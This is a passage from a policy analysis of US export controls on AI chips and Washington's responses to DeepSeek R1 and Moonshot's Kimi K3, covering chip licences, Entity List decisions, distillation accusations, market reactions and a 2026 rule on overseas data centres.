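RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson*, a commentary published on 5 February 2025 by a research organisation that works largely for the US government, likewise called for smarter controls rather than fewer. CSIS and RAND had no AI products to protect, but their researchers had spent years advising on the controls, and people seldom like to conclude that a policy they helped shape was a mistake.

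The chronology is sound and is probably the best explanation for R1, but anyone can repeat it after the next Chinese success. When BIS stopped H800 sales, Chinese firms could still buy the H20, and when it stopped H20 sales, they could still use chips in third countries. Anyone who believes that the controls have not yet worked should say by when they should have. The BIS officials who expected China to fall behind once Nvidia's Blackwell chips filled American data centres were in effect naming 2025 and 2026.

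The evidence from those years is mixed. In July 2026 the Chinese financial news service Yicai obtained minutes of a meeting between Liang and DeepSeek's investors. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported that DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies. Epoch AI had estimated about six months in January 2025, so the gap may have at least doubled. Liang blamed the gap on computing power and said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on chips. Neither he nor the company confirmed the minutes, and a founder talking to investors has a reason to say that more chips would solve his problems. In the same month, however, another Chinese company's model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world on a broad index of tests, which is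 hard to reconcile with the view that the controls had begun to hold back the whole industry.

The minutes also complicate the old dispute over how many chips DeepSeek had. According to them, the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. If so, it had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 in the spring of 2026, far below the 50,000 that SemiAnalysis had attributed to DeepSeek and High-Flyer together. Part of the difference may come from weaker H20s, which count for less than one chip each in such a conversion, or from machines that High-Flyer kept. It is also possible that SemiAnalysis overcounted or that DeepSeek understated its stock.

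### Amodei's case that efficiency makes chips matter more

Amodei took the position furthest from Brookings. He wrote that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". His reasoning can be set out in five steps:

- Developers who find a way to train models more cheaply do not save the money. They train better models for the same money or more.
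- AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips, and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.
- China cannot make that many good chips soon, and cannot smuggle them.
- AI can help to build better AI, so a temporary lead might become a lasting one.
- Therefore well-enforced controls will decide whether the United States and its allies alone have such systems, or China has them too.

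He used a simple example for the opening step. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train can solve 20 per cent of a set of programming tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, which can be written as

S = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(m × C)

where S is the score, C is the cost in millions of dollars and m is the gain in efficiency since the start. If engineers double efficiency, m becomes 2, and the model that scores 40 now costs $5 million. Amodei, like SemiAnalysis, thought that costs ordinarily fell about fourfold a year and that V3 was close to this trend. A model of the quality of Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less than the original, and V3 was perhaps a further factor of two below that quality, so a cost about eight times lower was normal. What was new, he wrote, was that a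 Chinese company had got there first.

The formula supports only part of his conclusion. If American companies can spend ten times as much on computing as Chinese ones, their lead is 20 × log₁₀(10), or 20 points, regardless of m, as long as both sides have the same methods. Efficiency raises both scores equally, so Amodei was right that cheaper training gives no reason to lift the controls. But it does not widen the American lead either. To show that the controls had become more important, he also had to claim that the same lead matters more as models become more capable. That claim rests entirely on his forecast of superhuman AI and of AI that improves itself. Someone who expects slower progress can accept everything he wrote about costs without concluding that the controls have become more urgent.

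The two sides will not always have the same methods. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can copy them, while those companies keep many of their own secret. Yet the minutes of 2026 suggest that DeepSeek still gets more out of each chip. Liang reportedly said that it had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of its American rivals' computing power. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a company with a twentieth of the chips and no better methods would need log 20 / log 4, or about 2.2 years, to reach its rivals' current level. DeepSeek estimated that it was 12 to 18 months behind, so better methods, or learning from American models, would have saved it roughly a year. This is rough arithmetic from unconfirmed figures, but it suggests that a shortage of chips slows a good laboratory by less than the shortage alone would imply.

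Anthropic had a clear commercial interest in the argument. It sells access to closed models, and a Chinese rival that gives comparable ones away threatens its prices. American companies also compete with Chinese ones for Nvidia's limited output. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting Claude's abilities to improve their own models. But Amodei had argued for stronger controls weeks before R1 became famous, and parts of the essay went against his company's interest. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek as an adversary, and he corrected his earlier statement in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s.

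In a February interview with ChinaTalk, he gave a second reason for wanting a lead. He said a country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe, which a country with a rival close behind could not do. He had estimated in the essay that V3 performed like American models seven to ten months older. A six-month pause would have used up most of such a lead, so the plan depended on controls working much better than they had so far.

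Amodei's aim of a lasting American lead carries a risk of preventive war. Theorists of such wars worry about leaders who believe that a rival is about to become unbeatable, and the lead Amodei hoped for would give Chinese leaders reason to believe this about the United States.

### The H20 licence and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The Trump administration's first decisions after R1 leaned towards tighter controls. In March 2025 BIS added 80 organisations to the Entity List, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which it accused of developing models for military use, and six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. DeepSeek was not on the list (Tom's Hardware, *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*).

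On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia told investors in a filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed, or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its stored data, was the H20's main strength, and the earlier rules had not limited it.

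Officials gave a narrower reason than competition in AI. They told Nvidia that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one, a use the United States had restricted since 2022. The Commerce Department said it was also acting on the president's instruction to protect "national and economic security". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued on the day of Nvidia's announcement that Tencent had already put H20s into a facility for training large models. It also said the machine DeepSeek used to train V3 probably broke the same rule.

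R1 probably had more influence on this decision than on any later one. DeepSeek's popularity had raised demand for the H20 chip, and the leaders of the House Select Committee had named the company when they wrote to the White House about the chip in January. But the timing also fits the trade dispute with China. In the same week, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to well over 100 per cent, and China had just begun to restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, motors and weapons.

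Nvidia first expected the licence to cost it $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. Its shares fell almost 7 per cent after the market closed, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia (2025) later put the charge at $4.5 billion. H20 sales had still reached $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April, about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue.

A month later the administration moved the other way. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of friendly countries. It issued new guidance the same day, including a warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. Trump was visiting Gulf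 states that week whose governments wanted to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips.

R1 does not explain this choice. If officials had concluded from DeepSeek that China was getting American chips through third countries, they would have wanted to keep the one rule aimed at those countries or replace it quickly. BIS promised a replacement but had not published one by June 2026, and it was not enforcing the old rule either, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). The gap may have let Chinese companies obtain the chips outside China. Yet a State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek itself had tried to get advanced chips through shell companies in South-East Asia.

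### Selling the H20 and H200 for a share of the revenue

In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20 after all, though the chip had not changed in three months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as only Nvidia's fourth-best product and said that selling it would keep Chinese programmers dependent on American technology. He also linked the sales to a trade deal in which China had agreed to supply rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a negotiating chip in the talks with China.

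In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales in China. Trump said that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Fifteen per cent of H20 sales in the quarter before the ban would have been about $690 million. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and that giving the government a share of the revenue would not make a dangerous chip safer to sell. The agreement also gave the government a financial interest in the sales it was supposed to police. The government earned little from the agreement because Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

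On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, this time with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's computing power. In January 2026 BIS changed its rules to match, so that it would review each application instead of presuming refusal. By then the H200 was more than two years old, and the newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits to China. SiliconANGLE (2026) nevertheless described the move as a significant departure from the policy of earlier administrations and a win for Nvidia.

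Nvidia argued that China's chipmakers were improving quickly and would replace American products if the ban continued. This resembles the Brookings argument, but it concerns hardware. Controls on a finished chip guarantee customers for its Chinese substitutes, and the revenue funds better ones. Huawei's progress fits the argument. Liang reportedly told his investors that Huawei's newest AI system was comparable in performance and price with Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the GB200 and GB300, and that the main limit was how many Huawei could make. American restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory are a likely cause of that limit, so the chip ban may have encouraged Huawei while these restrictions held back its output.

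If the new policy was meant to keep China buying American chips, it had little success in its first seven months. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the administration of treating the controls as a bargaining chip.

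Washington was by then less of an obstacle than Beijing. In August China approved its first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences granted case by case. The American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that the chips had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese products had already taken over the market. China's government evidently wanted its companies to depend on Chinese chips even when better ones were for sale. That weakens the claims that American sales would keep them loyal and that Washington's controls alone were pushing them towards Huawei.

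### The Entity List decision that Washington held back

The committee that chooses names for the Entity List is made up of officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and sometimes the Treasury. In 2025 it approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but BIS did not publish the additions. The Straits Times first reported this in June 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, who said the administration was trying to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) linked the delay to a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping.

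One source said that at least 75 of the approved companies worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Others had supplied Russian drones that were recovered in Poland in September 2025. Another source described dozens of companies that officials had identified as sellers of restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and makers of drones and robot dogs for the Chinese armed forces. Several of Reuters' sources said Kessler had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing any Chinese organisation.

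These accounts come from unnamed officials or their associates, who may have been frustrated that their work came to nothing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay and said only that it used many enforcement tools every day. The lack of new listings can be checked, however. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of CSIS. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, concluded that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

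A listing would have had a moderate practical effect on DeepSeek itself. Nvidia already needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to DeepSeek or any other company in China. A listing would have extended the requirement to ordinary American goods, software and technology, and the government would probably have refused licences. It could not have recalled R1's weights or stopped Americans from running them. It would have mattered more as an official finding that DeepSeek was a security risk. The committee had evidently accepted that claim, but the administration chose not to publish the finding.

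### How far R1 moved policy

The timing of these decisions matches the trade dispute much more closely than news about Chinese AI. Chinese laboratories kept releasing strong models through 2025, yet Washington loosened the rules for finished chips twice. It imposed the H20 licence requirement in the week of the highest tariffs and reversed it after China agreed to supply magnets. Additions to the Entity List stopped in October 2025, while Trump and Xi were negotiating the truce they announced at the end of that month, and the H200 decision came within six weeks of the announcement.

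Rare earths gave Beijing unusual leverage in these talks, because American defence, car and chip companies need them and China controls most of the supply. A Chinese embargo could stop American factories within weeks. Any benefits of denying China chips would take years to appear, and experts disagreed about their size. An administration that cared about both rare-earth supplies and chip controls would be tempted to relax the controls.

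Company lobbying is harder to separate from trade, because Nvidia and Beijing both gained from looser controls. Huang had frequent access to Trump, and the administration adopted his argument about keeping China on American technology almost word for word. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls won a licence requirement for the H20 and then lost it. Fear of Chinese retaliation can explain why the Entity List freeze also covered drone makers and suppliers of Russian weapons, but Nvidia's lobbying cannot, because the company had little to gain from protecting them.

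R1 itself probably had a real but limited effect. It helped bring about the H20 licence requirement, made DeepSeek a candidate for the Entity List, and gave every camp a new example for a position it already held. It did not determine the direction of policy. In December 2025, less than eleven months after R1 had supposedly shocked Washington, Trump agreed to let China buy a better chip than the one DeepSeek had used to train R1.

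## Kimi K3 and the harder American response of 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which surprised investors and officials in Washington as R1 had. Donald Trump was still president, and the arguments about chips and distillation were already familiar. An important difference from R1 was that Moonshot did not present K3 as cheap.

### A model near the frontier at a frontier price

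K3 is a mixture of experts like R1, but about four times as large, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses 16 of its 896 experts and about 104 billion parameters on each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how such models are built. K3 therefore does nearly three times as much arithmetic per token as R1.

K3 can take in a million tokens at once. An ordinary model compares each new token with a stored record of every earlier one, so long documents take a lot of computation. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. The other 24 layers keep the record but compress it with a version of the method DeepSeek used in V3. Moonshot had already tried much the same mix of layers on a model one fifty-eighth the size.

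K3 was available to paying users from the first day, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026)). It did so under its own licence, not the MIT licence DeepSeek chose for R1. The files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026)), so holding the model in memory takes about 20 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and few people could run it themselves. Share prices fell, and the White House made its first accusations, before outsiders could inspect the weights.

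K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga ranks it third on the index, but Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* ranks it fourth. K3 came second to Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that K3 scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631 in a ranking of web-page design based on people's preferences. On the usual formula for such ratings, a user would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−48/400)), or about 57 per cent.

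The table gives Taboga's figures for K3 and some of its competitors. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, and the last column is the cost of running every test in the index.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Tokens per second | Cost of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 73.4 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 57.6 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 68.7 | $3,443 |
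| Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 4.40 | 176.8 | $712 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 used about 130 million of them to finish the tests, roughly twice the median for other models. At $15 per million, they cost $1,950, four-fifths of the total. The tests therefore cost only 29 per cent less to run on K3 than on GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas R1's price had been about a twenty-seventh of o1-preview's. K3 was also the slowest model in the comparison. Within days Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

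### Why Zhipu fell and Nvidia did not fall far

Investors reacted to K3 at once. Taboga compared closing prices on 15 and 17 July with those on 24 and 27 January 2025.

| Share or index | After R1 (%) | After K3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| World shares | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
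| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| MiniMax | no price | −17.1 |
| Zhipu AI | no price | −35.1 |

The identical falls in the S&P 500 are largely a coincidence. In January 2025 Nvidia accounted for about four-fifths of the index's fall. If Nvidia had the same weight in July 2026, its 4.6 per cent fall took only about 0.3 percentage points off the index, a fifth of the index's fall. With the betas used earlier for R1, 1.76 and 2.36, a market fall of 1.5 per cent implies a fall in Nvidia of 2.6 to 3.5 per cent. Nvidia's abnormal return was therefore between −1 and −2 per cent, compared with about −14 per cent after R1.

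Taboga attributes the difference to what investors could infer from each release. R1 had cast doubt on the demand for chips, but K3 was large and expensive to run and gave investors no such reason to worry. It added supply at roughly the existing price, which was bad news for competitors that sell little except access to a model, such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they own cloud services and have many customers who would not leave because a rival's model scored better. Thinly traded futures tied to the expected share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet listed, fell by 5.0 and 1.8 per cent respectively.

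Taboga's account fits Zhipu less well than it first appears. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 still cost less than a third as much as K3 for output and was more than five times as fast, so customers who wanted a cheap model had little reason to switch. But Zhipu no longer made the best open-weight model, and its share price may have depended heavily on that position.

Other news makes the comparison harder. Many companies were reporting earnings, investors were already revaluing semiconductor shares, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. World shares fell almost twice as much as after R1, which suggests that some of July's fall was unrelated to AI. Nvidia's small abnormal loss could easily have come from the wider revaluation of chip companies. None of this obviously explains Zhipu's loss of a third of its value in two days, so the Chinese losses are better evidence of K3's effect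 than Nvidia's.

### The White House accuses Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of acquiring servers containing Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. He added that the company had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). He also claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3.

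The claim about the chips had two parts with different legal standing. The 2023 licence requirement already covered Chinese companies' operations abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated in guidance on 31 May. Quartz (2026) explained that Chinese companies might have been obtaining Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. If Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers without a licence, someone had broken the 2023 rule.

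BIS had earlier advised, however, that the export rules did not cover renting time on another company's servers, because the provider sends its customer no goods, software or technology, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. Moonshot could therefore have used GB300s in Thailand without anyone clearly breaking the law. Kratsios also said "likely", which shows that he was inferring what the chips were for.

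Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, VOA reported. Taboga wrote in October that the company had neither confirmed nor denied using data extracted from Claude in K3's training. Both accounts can be right, since a company could use some copied data and still attribute its progress to something else.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed with the White House about how to respond. He told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models, which he called excellent. Nvidia has more to gain from open-weight models than Anthropic or OpenAI because it sells chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever made it.

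After the accusations, a government spokesperson told The Information that BIS was formally investigating Moonshot and other Chinese companies over their use of Nvidia chips. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened China with sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

### How much distillation could explain

In February, before K3 appeared, Anthropic said that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they focused on reasoning, the use of software tools and programming. DeepSeek had used 800,000 examples to turn V3 into R1, so 3.4 million exchanges could have made a real difference to a model's training. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted further attempts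 by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying alone could produce a model like K3. Suppose that a model has learned only by imitating another, and that at each step of a task it has a probability ε of doing something its teacher would not have done. The chance that it goes astray at least once in T steps is

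1 − (1 − ε)^T

If ε, the chance of a mistake at each step, is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 5 per cent in a task of five steps and 63 per cent in a task of 100. After a mistake, the model faces situations its teacher's examples do not cover, so it is likely to make more. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the consequences of its own actions, so the model can learn to recover from mistakes. K3 did particularly well on long tasks, where a pure imitator should do badly. Moonshot had therefore probably done a good deal of reinforcement learning itself, though Claude's answers could have given that training a better starting point.

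The evidence of distillation is stronger than OpenAI's case against DeepSeek was in January 2025, because two companies have made specific accusations and one has given numbers. However, both compete with Moonshot, and no court has tested their claims. K3's architecture supports part of Moonshot's defence, since the company had developed it on an earlier model, but it does not show what data Moonshot used in later stages of training. Most likely, Moonshot used some copied data, and the copying explains only part of K3's ability.

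### Should Americans be allowed to use Chinese models?

Some officials wanted to stop American companies from using models such as K3. In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models, but officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked them. According to Zhang's Global Times article, Axios reported on 20 July 2026 that K3 had revived the idea. Some of the earlier opponents had since left the government.

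The main argument for restrictions was that illicit distillation is theft and that American customers reward it when they buy the resulting models. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called the practice "IP theft and industrial espionage". On this view, Chinese models are cheap partly because somebody else paid for research behind them, and American developers cannot compete with that for long.

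On 22 July the Little Tech Association sent the administration a letter from 179 startups, which argued that a ban would protect large American companies and act as "a tax on intelligence". The startups had a clear interest in cheap models. Taboga quotes one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek's. Two days later Nvidia and a broad group of technology companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which Taboga says most American AI laboratories signed. David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still had influence with Trump, also objected, writing that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop".

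A ban would also be hard to enforce because anyone can copy the weights. As with R1, only people who use the developer's online service send it their data. Taboga therefore suggests different rules for remote services and downloaded weights, and for ordinary and sensitive uses. An unnamed source told Axios that the real pressure was "slower and more durable", and came through government purchasing rules, threats of Entity List additions and campaigns to embarrass American companies that use Chinese models. Washington's formal measures that autumn limited Chinese access to computing power but left Americans free to download Chinese models.

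### A dialogue in September and Chinese controls in October

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese statement the next day called it the China-US AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. The agreement came two months after Bessent threatened sanctions, and neither government treated it as a reason to stop restricting technology.

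On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the country's list of export-controlled technologies, many of them in AI. They would prohibit 14 outright and require a licence for the other 26. The public had a month to comment, but exporters had to start registering their exports of all 40 at once, which no earlier revision of the list had required, according to ChinaTalk (2026). A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and training methods, if the model passed any one of three thresholds:

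- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the limit.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had passed this, including K3.
- It ranks among the world's ten best in public evaluations, whether for general performance, specialised ability, safety, amount of use or something else. The ministries did not name an evaluator, so officials would have wide discretion.

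The second threshold is a better measure of Chinese developers' strength than the first, because a mixture-of-experts model can be very large and still need relatively little computation to train. The ministries also said that the controls do not apply to technology already made public through open weights or publications. This exempts K3's published weights and gives other laboratories an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final.

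The draft is a change for Beijing, which had earlier restricted some DeepSeek employees' travel but let the company give its models away. It would also require an export licence for sales like that of Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese regulators had the deal reversed.

If Chinese laboratories began to keep their best models private, foreign governments would find those models harder to assess than R1, which anyone could download and test. President Biden's government had used the same limit of 10²⁶ operations, first in a 2023 order and then in the Diffusion Rule, which controlled the weights of closed American models. In November the Trump administration formally removed that control, as China was preparing its own.

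### The American rule on overseas data centres

The measure that came closest to answering Kratsios's complaint took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order had told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

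A chip supplier needs a licence under the rule if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 units per H100. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s, so a foreign data centre renting out such a cluster would be at almost three times the limit. The later training that produced R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, used only 512 H800s, or about 8 million units. The rule would therefore have covered V3's more expensive training but might have missed R1's.

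BIS closed several obvious ways around the limit:

- An operator cannot divide a Chinese customer's work between buildings, because linked data centres that share work count as one.
- A customer from a third country cannot rent chips to train a model for a Chinese company. The licence requirement depends on who finally benefits, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explained.
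- An operator that imported chips for permitted customers needs a licence before using them to supply Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- A supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. If the data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the forbidden use.

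BIS also required a separate licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. American-owned companies there are exempt if their suppliers report the sales. The data-centre rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule as well.

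Data centres already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies had 90 days to get a licence. In guidance on 1 December, BIS confirmed that the deadline was 17 February 2027. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, stressed that operators must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it. BIS will consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal, so the effect depends on how many it approves. The analysis also found it unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to them together, a data centre with several small Chinese customers could need a licence even if none of them could train a large model.

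BIS might not have the legal power to do all this. It had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over cloud services. WilmerHale read that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. Officials also disagreed about the rule. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS took the unusual step of disclaiming its own regulation, writing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act.

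K3 probably helped bring about the rule, since Kratsios had complained about chips in Thailand and Thailand is one of the five countries. But the gap was known before July, and other events also favoured tighter controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reported that observers expected Congress to closely examine how the administration dealt with chips reaching China. Days before the announcement, Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's customers in South-East Asia. He soon returned, but Nvidia, which had lobbied more successfully than any other company for looser rules, was in a weak position when the government tightened them.

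### The Entity List additions of 23 November

Four days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and several affiliates to the Entity List, along with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. An Alibaba spokesperson called the decision "erroneous" and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. The government had shelved DeepSeek's listing, as Reuters' sources had said in June, and in November it listed companies accused of supplying chips to Chinese developers rather than the best-known developers.

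Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on export controls under Biden, doubted that the listing would do much, because BIS had left out Footnote 4, a designation it had applied to earlier companies suspected of obtaining AI chips. Footnote 4 extends a listing to foreign-made goods produced with American technology, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagreed about the main effect, because a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. A listed company also faces a presumption of refusal, which is stricter than the case-by-case review under the rule of 19 November. Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker foreign-made processors and networking equipment. Malaysia's trade ministry advised the country's data centres not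 to provide the listed companies with space or services.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November. Reuters reported on 26 November that it was behind schedule, and one source said the American restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later, according to VOA. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

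The restrictions probably did not cause all of Zhipu's delay. The model was due in the month the rule took effect, and existing suppliers had until February to obtain licences. Data centres may have withdrawn capacity early out of caution, but large training runs are often late for ordinary reasons. The warning about Moonshot is a forecast that applies only if the company loses all its overseas computing power. An employee or associate might also exaggerate the harm to persuade officials to grant licences.

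Kyle Chan of Brookings argued that measures against distillation take effect sooner than limits on computing power, because developers use other models' answers in the later stages of training, when they improve a model between major releases. Limits on computing power matter more when a company trains a new model from scratch. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought Moonshot and Alibaba were more exposed than competitors because they relied more on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Zhipu and DeepSeek had been working with Huawei to adapt to its Ascend processors.

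Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips could support long training runs. Chan expected the performance gap with American models to widen at first, but he thought Chinese developers would become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions in the longer run. If he is right, the rule gives the United States a temporary lead, but the country loses some of its influence over Chinese developers.

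### The two releases compared

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Close to o1 at about 1/27 of the price | Close to the best closed models at a similar price |
| Market | S&P 500 −1.5%, with the largest losses among suppliers of computing power | S&P 500 −1.5%, with the largest losses among rival Chinese laboratories |
| Speed of the market | About a week | At once |
| First White House reaction | After 7 days, Trump's "wake-up call" | After 6 days, Kratsios's accusations |
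| First new chip restriction | H20 licence requirement, after 79 days | Rule on overseas data centres, after 126 days |
| Other American instruments | Bans on government devices, a congressional investigation | BIS investigation, threat of sanctions, Entity List additions, AI dialogue |
| Chinese government | Honours for the founder, limits on staff travel | Draft export controls on AI |
| Military steps found | None | None |

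Washington was harsher towards Moonshot than it had been towards DeepSeek, but it took longer to impose a new chip restriction. The models alone don't explain either delay, because the H20 decision came during a tariff dispute and the November rule followed the Megaspeed scandal. Officials first responded to K3 in July 2026 with an accusation, whereas Trump had welcomed the idea of cheaper AI in January 2025. They had spent eighteen months hearing claims about distillation and smuggled chips, and they saw K3 as another example.

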